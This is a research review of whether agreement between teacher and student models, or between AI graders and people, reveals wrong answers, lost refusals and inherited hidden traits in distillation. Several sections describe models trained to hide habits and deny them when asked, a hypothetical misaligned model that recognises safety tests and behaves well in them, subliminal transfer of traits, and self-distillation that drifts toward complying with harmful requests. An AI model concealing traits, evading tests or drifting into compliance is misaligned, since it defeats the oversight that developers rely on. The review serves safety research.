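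Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *DiffGate*, reached a similar result without a threshold. They averaged the disagreement between a Qwen3-8B teacher and a distilled 1.7-billion-parameter student over each response. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen wrong response has higher average disagreement than a randomly chosen right one. Chance would give 50%.

| Test | Disagreement per token, right | Disagreement per token, wrong | Wrong response has more |
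|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.150 | 0.148 | 50% |
| DeepMath (mathematics) | 0.188 | 0.184 | 49% |
| MBPP+ (code) | 0.478 | 0.551 | 60% |

Disagreement is thus useless for spotting wrong mathematics and mildly informative about wrong code. Total disagreement over a response predicts failure better, but Tiwari and colleagues point out that the total grows with length, which itself predicts failure. Ma's data show the same effect, with wrong responses averaging 1,270 tokens and right ones 793. A wrong response had about 103 high-divergence tokens and a right one 49, although the rates per token are similar.

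### Why filtering by outcome did not help

Ma tried three ways of using the final answer in training, each with two random seeds and 150 training steps. Ordinary on-policy distillation kept responses with wrong final answers, while a "correct-only" version ignored them. The third version also ignored them for distillation, but made right responses more likely relative to wrong ones for the same problem.

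| Training method | Final accuracy | Agreement-on-failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 76.2% | 28.3% |
| Correct responses only | 75.2% | 27.5% |
| Correct only, with contrast | 77.0% | 33.4% |

The accuracy differences are too small to rank the methods, because a single run tested on 512 problems has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points. Agreement-on-failure did not fall consistently, and the contrast method raised it with both seeds.

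Ma's explanation is that all three methods lack information about position. A method that uses only a token's divergence and whether the whole response failed cannot distinguish a sound step before the first error from an empty step after it. Keeping wrong responses trains on both steps, ignoring them discards both, and contrasting whole responses makes both less likely. Ma suggests, but did not test, three sources of the missing information: a correctness label for each step, continuations that the teacher writes from points in the student's response, and a comparison that finds where right and wrong responses to the same problem start to differ.

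Agreement-on-failure is also a poor target for training. It equals the share of tokens that are in wrong responses multiplied by the share of those tokens with low divergence, which starts above 0.9. A student could lower it by writing shorter wrong answers, without solving more problems.

### The few disagreements that matter

In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) let the teacher intervene in the student's text. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, and the teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had the same most probable next token at 86% of positions, but the student's accuracy was 28.4% and the teacher's was 76.9%.

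Most of that gap comes from the other 14% of positions. When the researchers replaced the student's token with the teacher's choice at about 90% of the disagreements, around 408 tokens per response, accuracy rose to 74.5%. With about 25 replacements, accuracy was 18 percentage points higher when they chose the positions with the highest KL than when they chose disagreements at random. Disagreement therefore helps decide where to correct a response, even though its average level does not show whether the response needs correcting.

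Li and colleagues also took 40 failed responses to ten problems that the teacher always solved and the student never did. Replacing a single token raised the success rate only from 9.9% to 11.3%. Letting the teacher write everything from that point on raised it by about 80 percentage points compared with letting the student try again. The teacher could therefore still recover many of these responses, although this was harder from later starting points.

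Divergence can be low even when the rescue rate is this high. Suppose that at each of ten points after an error, the student continues with probability 0.99 and the teacher with probability 0.70, because the teacher has a 30% chance of stopping to correct the mistake. Each of the student's ten tokens has a d of about 0.05, well below Ma's threshold. But a teacher writing the continuation itself would have corrected the mistake by the tenth point 97% of the time. Having the teacher continue the response reveals this difference, which scoring the student's tokens one by one misses.

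Rising agreement did not reliably improve the answers either. After on-policy distillation, the student adopted the teacher's preference at 35.5% of the original disagreements, but new disagreements appeared, equal to 12.9% of the original number. Top-1 agreement on the original responses must therefore have risen from 86% to about 89%. Across several pairs of models, Li and colleagues found that accuracy could stall or fall while agreement kept improving.

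### Agreement produced by repetition

Repetition, unlike the errors in Ma's study, increases agreement. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) distilled a Qwen3-8B teacher into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a student that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. On a fixed set of mathematics problems, the share of responses containing a repetitive loop rose from 16.8% before distillation to 48.4% after. One response repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

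In another response, the student kept writing "You are a helpful assistant." As it repeated the sentence, both models became nearly certain of the next token. The response was useless, but top-1 agreement reached 100% and the median KL divergence fell to 0.0004. In a controlled test on many loops, sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence by a factor of 63.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the teacher would break out of a loop. They cut off the student's looping responses 200 tokens after the repetition began and had the teacher write the next 256 tokens. The teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases, meaning that at least 80% of the eight-token sequences it wrote had already appeared in the last part of the student's text. The teacher always took its most probable token in this test. Random sampling would give it more chances to leave the loop, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower.

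*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that long, repetitive responses received high teacher scores even before training, although the teacher rarely produced such responses itself. A high score for the student's text therefore doesn't show that the teacher would write similar text.

The cause of the loops is less certain. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the growth in response length to mismatched end markers. A base student and a teacher trained for conversation can use different tokens to end a response. When the student writes its own end marker, the teacher gives that marker a low probability, even if the teacher would also end the response there, so the student learns not to stop. In the paper's Qwen3 experiment, the student's probability for its usual end marker fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero.

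Counting the different end markers as one action greatly reduced the problem in three model families, but in another experiment it did not prevent a later increase in length. Yu and colleagues used the same base student with a similar teacher, so mismatched end markers may explain part of the rise in loops they observed. The teacher's tendency to continue a loop doesn't depend on how the loop began.

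The proposed remedy, TIDE, corrects the student only at positions where the two models disagree. Where the student gives its own token far more probability than the teacher does, TIDE limits the size of the penalty so that a few extreme tokens cannot dominate training. Where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's 16 most probable tokens, TIDE raises their probability directly. Ordinary on-policy distillation can hardly do this, because it scores only tokens that the student writes. Among positions where the teacher's most probable token was outside the student's top 16, that token had less than a 1% chance of appearing in four attempts 95.5% of the time.

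| Method | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens | Responses without a final answer in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 6.9% | 22,395 | 65.5% |
| AOPD, an earlier alternative | 18.3% | 5,894 | 4.7% |
| TIDE | 20.3% | 7,294 | 5.4% |

Ordinary distillation did not change the student's accuracy. TIDE nearly tripled it, but AOPD achieved most of the same improvement. When the student and teacher were more alike before training, TIDE was only one percentage point more accurate than ordinary distillation.

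A separate comparison supports the idea that the student learns little from tokens where it already agrees with the teacher. Training on the 60% of positions where the models agreed most gave 7.2% accuracy, while training on the 20% where they disagreed most gave 14.6%. But training only on the positions with the most disagreement did not stop the loops, since average length grew to nearly 30,000 tokens.

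### From wrong answers to misaligned behaviour

These are failures of reasoning and output quality, such as wrong sums and endless loops. Developers don't want them, but none of these experiments shows a teacher's token scores failing to detect deception or compliance with harmful requests.

Researchers could extend the result by repeating Ma's table with a safety label in place of the final answer. They would give students harmful requests, mark which responses comply, and compare token divergence between compliant responses and refusals, using the same independence calculation. The teacher would have to refuse those requests reliably when it answers from scratch, because agreement with an unsafe teacher would only mean that the student shares its faults. Showing that training makes a student less safe while agreement rises would also require refusal rates from before and after training.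 *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) tracks such rates throughout on-policy distillation, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests.

Results on harmful requests might differ from those in mathematics, because the opening words of a reply often determine whether a model refuses. A cautious teacher could disagree strongly with the first five tokens of a harmful reply and agree with the next 495. Agreement would be 99%, but the five disagreements would be easy to find.

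The closest existing evidence comes from *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The teacher is a copy of the student with added instructions to refuse harmful requests. The student begins a reply, the teacher finishes it, and a grader judges whether the full reply is safe. The share of safe replies fell sharply as the student's opening grew longer. Early in training, the share was below the paper's 75% threshold for openings of 256 tokens or more. After 50 training steps, it met the threshold even for openings of 1,024 tokens, because the student's openings had become safer.

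This is the safety counterpart of a teacher failing to rescue a solution, but it doesn't establish that token agreement was high on the unsafe text. An average KL would be a poor measure of safety there, because the tokens Liu and colleagues classed as relevant to safety accounted for only 7.3% of the total divergence. Most of the rest reflected differences in style or wording.

Training on student-written text is not necessarily worse for safety. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) distilled a teacher whose safety training had begun during pretraining. The student resisted attacks better when it learned from the teacher's scores on student-written text than when it learned from teacher-written text.

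## Safety behaviour that students lose or inherit

Distillation can leave a student unsafe in two ways. The student may match its teacher on ordinary tasks but lose a behaviour that those tasks don't test, such as refusing harmful requests. The two models then disagree only on prompts that the comparison leaves out. The student may also copy its teacher's faults, which raises the agreement figure because the models agree on prompts where both are wrong.

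Few experiments on either failure measured how often the student and teacher agree. Most instead counted how often the student complied with harmful requests, so the claim that high agreement would have hidden the problem in those experiments is an inference.

### Refusals lost in training on harmless tasks

The three students in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* had learned to refuse harmful requests before distillation began. Each had 2 or 3 billion parameters and learned from a larger model of the same family, using about 15,000 everyday instructions with reference answers. Half of the loss came from the reference answers and half from the teacher's probabilities. Some students trained on text with a chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and others on the same text without it. All the tests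 used the template, as a deployed chatbot would.

The table shows the share of harmful requests from two standard collections that each student complied with. The last column is for students trained only on the reference answers, with no teacher.

| Student and test | Before | Distilled, no template | Distilled, template | No teacher, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
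| LLaMA-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |

Gemma's compliance with unsafe requests on SORRY-Bench more than tripled when it was trained with the template. During the same training, the overlap between its answers and the reference answers, a common measure of usefulness, rose from 22.4 to 30.2. A developer who measured only usefulness would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in unsafe compliance.

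Training can weaken a student's safety behaviour even without a teacher. Training on the reference answers alone weakened safety as much as learning from a teacher did for Gemma on SORRY-Bench and for Qwen on both SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. On HarmBench, though, LLaMA and Gemma complied with harmful requests clearly more often after learning from a teacher.

The paper attributes the damage mainly to the student's template, but its figures suggest that the damage depends on the combination of the student's and teacher's templates. LLaMA complied with 11.4% or 13.4% of HarmBench requests when only one of the models saw the template, compared with 29.8% when neither did and 39.8% when both did. Gemma's compliance also jumped to 51.4% only when both models saw the template, and was 18.3% when only the student did.

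The experiment measured compliance and usefulness but not agreement with the teacher, so we have to infer that high agreement would hide the rise in compliance. That inference is safe for ordinary traffic. If one prompt in a hundred calls for a refusal, a 35-point rise in compliance on those prompts may lower overall agreement by only about a third of a percentage point.

### Learning from refusals and from reasoning

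Training the student on refusals can make it less safe, even though it seems an obvious remedy. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three students on the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages, including six that were not in the training data. The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of these test prompts.

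Zhang and colleagues did not report how often students and teacher agreed, but the rates limit how often the models could have agreed on "unsafe or not".

| Student | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Possible agreement with teacher, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 75.3% to 81.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 88.6% to 94.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 83.0% to 89.2% |

Comparing the student's replies with the teacher's on these prompts would have revealed Gemma's failure but might have missed Qwen's. Qwen could agree with the teacher almost 95% of the time while giving more than two and a half times as many unsafe replies. Repeated runs confirmed that safety deteriorated in Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's change was within the noise.

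About a third of o1-mini's replies discussed the sensitive subject carefully, without causing harm, instead of simply refusing. When Zhang and colleagues removed these replies from the training data, two of the three students became safer. But the replies can't fully explain the students' loss of safety. All three students also lost between 4.6 and 7.8 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, so they seem to have forgotten things more generally.

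The results are more mixed for students of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek's R1-Distill students with standard instruction-tuned models of similar size.

| Behaviour | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests | 80% | 20% |
| Stereotyped replies to neutral prompts | 4.9% | 10.5% |
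| Refusals to answer ordinary moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Private details leaked, no examples in the prompt | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Private details leaked, after examples of leaking | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Private details leaked, after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |

The distilled models complied far more with harmful requests and refused far more harmless questions, yet they protected private information better. A single "safety" score would have hidden these changes by averaging them. Good results on ordinary tasks don't show that a model is safe either. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version solves 82% of school mathematics problems and complies with 79.75% of HarmBench requests.

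It is less clear that these students lost anything. DeepSeek built most of them from models without the safety training given to the instruction-tuned versions, so the students may never have learned the refusals.

Kini and colleagues computed the KL divergence between each student and an instruction-tuned model, rather than between the student and its teacher. This measures how much the student changed, not how closely it matched its teacher, so we can only infer whether agreement with the teacher would have hidden the problem. KL divergence was also an inconsistent warning sign. On neutral prompts in the toxicity test, it was 357 for a small distilled model and 346 for one trained by reinforcement learning, but average toxicity rose by 2.6 points across the distilled models and 13.7 points across those trained by reinforcement learning.

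Distillation can also teach a compliant student to refuse. In an example from *Can Native Safety Travel?*, someone asks for tools that collect email addresses from websites. After 250 training steps, the student apologises but still describes some popular tools. After 500 steps, it refuses. A matching rule that checks for an opening apology would have counted the 250-step reply as agreeing with the teacher's refusal, even though the reply was still harmful.

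*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) is unusual in directly measuring the distance between student and teacher. The teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra safety information in its prompt. Adding this information cut unsafe replies from 20.3% to 5.8% for one Qwen model. The paper compares the KL divergence between student and teacher before and after training, separately for four languages that were in the training data and six that were not.

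### Faults that student and teacher share

Suppose a developer gives a teacher and its student the same 1,000 harmful prompts. The teacher refuses 800. The student refuses 780 of those and 20 others.

| | Student refuses | Student complies |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher refuses | a = 780 | b = 20 |
| Teacher complies | c = 20 | d = 180 |

Raw agreement is 96%. Each model refuses 80% of the prompts, so chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.875. Refusals are common here, so rarity does not distort these figures. The student complies with only 2.5% of the prompts its teacher refuses, but both models comply with the same 180 harmful requests.

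The alternatives to kappa don't reveal the 180 shared failures either. Youden's J is 0.875, PABAK is 0.92 and AC1 is 0.94. All three are calculated from the four cells, and cell d counts every prompt on which both models comply, whether or not they should have. Correcting for chance cannot identify the shared failures, which are not due to chance if the student learned them from its teacher.

Shared failures can be detected only by checking the models' responses against independent labels. If people label all 1,000 prompts as ones to refuse, both models fail on 20% of them, and the teacher also fails on 90% of the prompts the student fails on. A student that correctly refused all 1,000 prompts would agree with this teacher on only 80% of them, with a kappa of 0.

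Even a carefully chosen teacher can make many mistakes. Llama Guard 3 did best of the teachers that da Cruz Filho and colleagues tried for their safety classifiers, with a macro-F1 of 0.517. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the seven categories of harm, and a perfect score is 1. Because the teacher was this imperfect, it mattered that they chose not to let it label the benchmark.

The teacher let 26.4% of the harmful prompts through, and one of its students let through 29.2%. The researchers did not report how often the two agreed, and with these rates the two models could have made the same decision on anywhere from 44.4% to 97.2% of the harmful prompts. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the student inherited the teacher's misses. Every model did badly on some categories, such as harmful advice, and the researchers suspect that this is partly because of how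 those categories were defined.

The researchers also corrected the teacher's labels where they had other evidence. Two of the training collections consist entirely of harmful requests, so any "safe" verdict on them had to be wrong. The researchers replaced about 150 labels, using a second model or the collection's own labels, and dropped another 90 prompts. This kind of correction is possible only for errors that someone already knows about.

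### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing harmful text from the training data does not stop every fault from passing to the student. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their basic experiment has five steps:

1. A system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues short lists of numbers.
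3. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They train a student on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. The student starts as a copy of the same model.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's preferred animal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) used 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. In the most favourable set-up, the student named the cat 87% of the time.

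Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can carry such a preference. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, known as a steering vector, which slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to write. The student can imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

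This also explains why the effect depends on a shared base model. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, so a shift that accounts for one model's numbers means little in another. Feng and colleagues did find some transfer between different base models, but it was weak.

Agreement between student and teacher on number lists cannot reveal whether the student has learned the preference, because learning it helps the student match the lists. Blank and colleagues found that training brought the student closer to its teacher internally and in its predictions of the teacher's text. Neither they nor Feng and colleagues reported how often the two models gave the same output, so the claim that agreement hides the preference is inferred from the experiment's design.

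König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, applied the idea to refusals. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse by subtracting a steering vector from its activations, then trained a student on its replies to 1,000 harmless prompts. The table shows how compliance with 100 harmful requests changed as the steering became stronger.

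| Steering | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| −0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| −0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| −0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The paper summarises the effect as a transfer ratio, the rise in the student's compliance divided by the rise in the teacher's. At the strongest setting, the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61 for Qwen2.5 and 0.32 for Llama-2. The unsteered row is a control, and it shows that training on harmless replies alone did not cause the change. However, the experiment had no control with a random steering direction, and a strongly steered teacher may also answer harmless prompts noticeably differently.

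König and colleagues did not measure agreement between teacher and student. The most strongly steered Qwen2.5 teacher and its student could have agreed on at most 68% of the harmful requests, because the student was still much safer. It is unknown whether they agreed closely on harmless prompts, which would have hidden the change.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, come closer to measuring concealment. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept a risk of human harm in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered the same science questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. The two versions would have chosen different next tokens at about 2% of positions in these answers.

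Students trained on the two sets of answers behaved very differently in later tests of whether a model avoids harm even when that means achieving less of its goal. The last column shows the results when the researchers excluded the tokens on which the teachers differed.

| Student | Avoids harm, cautious teacher | Avoids harm, harm-accepting teacher | Gap in points | Gap without differing tokens |
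|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 | 9.5 |

Accuracy on new science questions differed by less than two points within each pair. Excluding an equal number of other tokens did not consistently shrink the gap, so the rare differences accounted for much of the effect. A large part of it remained when they were excluded.

The 2% compares two teachers rather than a teacher and its student, but it limits what agreement can show. If two teachers choose the same next token at 98% of positions, a student's agreement with one can differ from its agreement with the other by at most two percentage points. Agreement of 95% on such text would therefore be almost no evidence of which teacher's attitude to harm the student had picked up. Standard refusal tests would have missed this too, since the students showed no consistent difference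 on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

Unlike the students in the number experiments, these students did not share a base model with their teachers. Written reasoning may carry a teacher's attitude in more ways than numbers can. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the teacher was a Mistral model.

A test for the teacher's exact trait can also miss what a student inherits. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals and cities. When a teacher preferred emerald, its student's preference for green could increase more than its preference for emerald. In 678 of 900 comparisons, the trait that increased most was not the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong compared each student with an earlier version of itself, not with its teacher, so this too is only indirect evidence about agreement. It suggests that a developer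 who finds one kind of dangerous behaviour in a teacher should test its students for related kinds.

### Does low-rank training cause the effect?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. LoRA leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the correction can change the matrix.

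Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning results from fine-tuning with LoRA. After training on 10,000 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 1.0% of its answers at LoRA rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before training. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, produced no effect. The preference also depended on context. At rank 32, removing the system prompt used in training reduced the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%.

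Feng and colleagues dispute the pattern. Lower ranks need larger learning rates, and when the researchers tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. Full fine-tuning still produced almost no transfer with 25,800 lists (3%, compared with 87% at rank 1). But penalties that kept a high-rank correction small restored transfer. More data also restored it, though full fine-tuning needed far more lists than LoRA at rank 2.

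On this account, the cause is any constraint, such as LoRA, that pushes the student towards a simple solution. The argument is persuasive because several different constraints had the same effect. The percentages are best cases, though, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each setting.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also found the effect outside low-rank training. With 100,000 lists, the preference of a model that handles images and text increased by a similar amount on average at ranks 8 and 256, and fully fine-tuned students of a teacher that preferred cats still produced cats more often than the original model.

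"Artefact" is therefore too strong a word, but the dispute matters for reading the safety results because König and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and the template experiment all used LoRA. Their figures may not carry over to full fine-tuning on a similar amount of data. The papers in this dispute measure the student's preferences, not its match with the teacher, so they don't settle whether agreement would reveal the trait.

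### Repeated self-distillation

A model can also drift away from safe behaviour when it is its own teacher. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, added a short cue, such as "Excellent", to the teacher's prompt and trained the same model to reproduce the teacher's predictions when its own prompt lacked the cue. The updated model then became the next teacher. The training set was 20 harmful prompts, all of which the model initially refused or answered safely.

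When the teacher wrote the training text, compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B. When the student wrote it, compliance reached between 47% and 57%. Adding the cue to a prompt without training did not raise compliance, so the cue does not work simply by persuading the model to comply. The cue "Do not help with my request" caused no such rise even after training. Performance on mathematics and instruction-following stayed intact, so ordinary benchmarks would not have detected the change.

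Feedback from a simulated user who praised the refusals also raised Qwen3's compliance, to as much as 64%. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not raise it, but harmless prompts that the researchers selected for their expected effect on safety raised it to 83%. These results show what can happen rather than what usually happens, partly because the researchers reported each model at its most misaligned point in training.

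Each update reduces the KL divergence between student and teacher, but the reported results are compliance scores, not agreement figures, so it is again an inference that high agreement hid the misalignment. To see how it could, suppose each round switches the model from refusing to complying on 2% of all harmful prompts. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would find 98% agreement on these prompts every time and see nothing unusual, even though after 33 rounds compliance would have risen from 31% to 97% and agreement with the original model would have fallen to 34%.

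### Distillation as an audit of the teacher

If hidden traits pass to students, a student might reveal traits that its teacher hides. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested this idea at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They worry about a capable, misaligned model that recognises safety tests and behaves well in them. Its student might learn the misalignment without becoming as good at hiding it.

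Prasanna and colleagues used 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B as teachers, each with a different hidden habit, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Earlier researchers had trained these models to deny the habit when asked. Prasanna and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.3-70B on each teacher's replies to ordinary chat prompts, then asked the student 50 questions about its behaviour under three system prompts.

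| System prompt | Teachers that admitted the habit | Students that admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4% | 16% |
| Honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Direct question | 22% | 65% |

These are average rates of admission. The student figures are the highest reached at any point in training, while each teacher was evaluated only once. This favours the students, but the researchers report that the result does not depend on this choice. In a separate test that supports the result, an AI auditor that did not know the habit used three answers to identify at least its topic, and succeeded 78% of the time for students and 38% for teachers.

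The students did not learn the habits just by seeing examples of them. One teacher became more cheerful as a conversation went on. Single replies cannot show this habit, yet the teacher's students described it in over 80% of answers to the direct question. Removing every training reply that displayed a teacher's habit did not significantly change how often students admitted to the habit.

Prasanna and colleagues measured how often students admitted to a habit, not how closely they agreed with their teacher, but their results show why high agreement would be undesirable here. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would deny the habit just as often. For some habits, admissions rose early in training and then fell, so the student was most informative before training ended. It may have learned the habit first and the denial later.

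The method has clear limits. An 8-billion-parameter student with a different base model admitted the habit only 18% of the time when asked directly, less often than the teachers did. Students of teachers that had learned denial by another training method admitted it only 7% of the time. The method is meant for models that can recognise tests and so evade them, but none of the teachers was capable enough to do that.

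A misaligned student is also imperfect evidence against its teacher. o1-mini gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of prompts, while its Gemma student did so for 21.6%. A reply to a reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog called it "pretty unlikely" that an aligned teacher would accidentally produce a misaligned student, which may be right for hidden goals but is wrong for refusals. Prasanna and colleagues' control is a better safeguard against wrongly blaming the teacher. They distilled a teacher with no hidden habit and checked how often its student "admitted" to each of the 14 habits. The rate was at most 1.5% for 12 habits, but it was 16.5% for the other two, mostly because the direct question prompted the model to invent a goal.

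They also tried the reverse, passing on mathematical skill without an unwanted trait. When a Llama student was trained on 16,000 mathematical and chat replies from a Qwen teacher with a favourite animal, it named that animal 34% of the time. Training on only 1,000 of the replies, 16 times each, cut this to 2% without reducing the gain in mathematics. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that transfer depends on the number of different examples. Telling the student during training that it loved the animal also worked, apparently because it then did not have to learn the preference as a default. But this worked only when the instruction described the trait precisely, which a developer cannot do without knowing what is wrong with the teacher.

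## Agreement between AI graders and human labels

Researchers usually use an AI grader to count harmful replies by the thousand, so their results are only as accurate as its verdicts. They validate the grader by its match rate, the share of sampled outputs that it labels the same way people do. The best-known example is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which six chatbots answered MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and voted for one of them or for a tie. GPT-4 compared each pair twice, once in each order, and a change of verdict counted as a tie. The table gives the match rates for the first part of the questions.

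| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Votes without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The paper's headline figure of over 80% agreement comes from the second row. Taking the random rates as chance agreement gives GPT-4 a kappa of about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. Leaving out ties removes 484 of the 1,343 votes, and the rounded figures imply that GPT-4 and people agreed on only about a third of the 484. Agreement also depended on how much the chatbots being compared differed in quality, rising from 70% for similar chatbots to nearly 100% for those far apart.

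### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran a much larger test, with 21 graders from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. The JudgeBench labels record which answer is correct, while the RewardBench labels record which is better. The table shows six of the graders, with each one's rank by kappa in brackets.

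| Grader | MT-Bench match | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench match | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 96.4% | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 95.6% | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 66.4% | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 86.8% | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
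| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 (18) | 64.5% | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 (21) | 69.6% | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |

Some changes of rank are probably noise. Neighbouring graders in the MT-Bench ranking differ in kappa by less than 0.01 on average, while a kappa from 2,391 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.015. Llama's fall from 5th to 20th is more than noise, because it found the correct answer on JudgeBench only 66.4% of the time (guessing would give 50%). MT-Bench tests whether a grader shares people's preferences and JudgeBench tests whether it can spot a wrong answer, so a developer can't infer from a good MT-Bench result that a grader will spot wrong answers. The researchers switched off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so some graders might do better with it on.

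### Match rates and kappas from different items

On MT-Bench, match rates run from 79% to 85% and kappas only from 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and explain it by the balance of the three possible answers, which they say puts chance agreement at about one third. The arithmetic doesn't support this. With chance agreement of one third, Gemini 3.1 Pro's match rate of 84.9% would give

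kappa = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

The reported value is 0.511, which would require chance agreement of 0.69. If the grader and the people used the answers at the same rates, one of the three answers would have to make up about 82% of the verdicts, which is far from balanced. Balanced labels minimize chance agreement when both parties have the same rates, but the paper states that they raise it.

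A more likely explanation is that the match rate and kappa are calculated from different sets of comparisons. The match rate excludes comparisons that people called ties. Norman and colleagues give the formula for kappa in the appendices but don't say whether it excludes ties too. The following analysis is an inference from their published numbers, and they do not confirm it.

Suppose people label 1,000 comparisons and call 200 of them ties, but the grader never declares a tie.

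| | Grader prefers first | Grader prefers second | Grader declares a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer first | 340 | 60 | 0 |
| People prefer second | 60 | 340 | 0 |
| People declare a tie | 100 | 100 | 0 |

When ties in the human labels are excluded, the grader matches 680 of 800 labels, or 85%, and kappa is 0.70. When ties are included, it matches 680 of 1,000, or 68%, chance agreement is 40%, and kappa is 0.47. A paper that combined the first match rate with the second kappa would report 85% and 0.47, similar to the figures for MT-Bench.

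AI graders seem to rarely declare ties. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 struggled to identify ties and gave that label to only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons.

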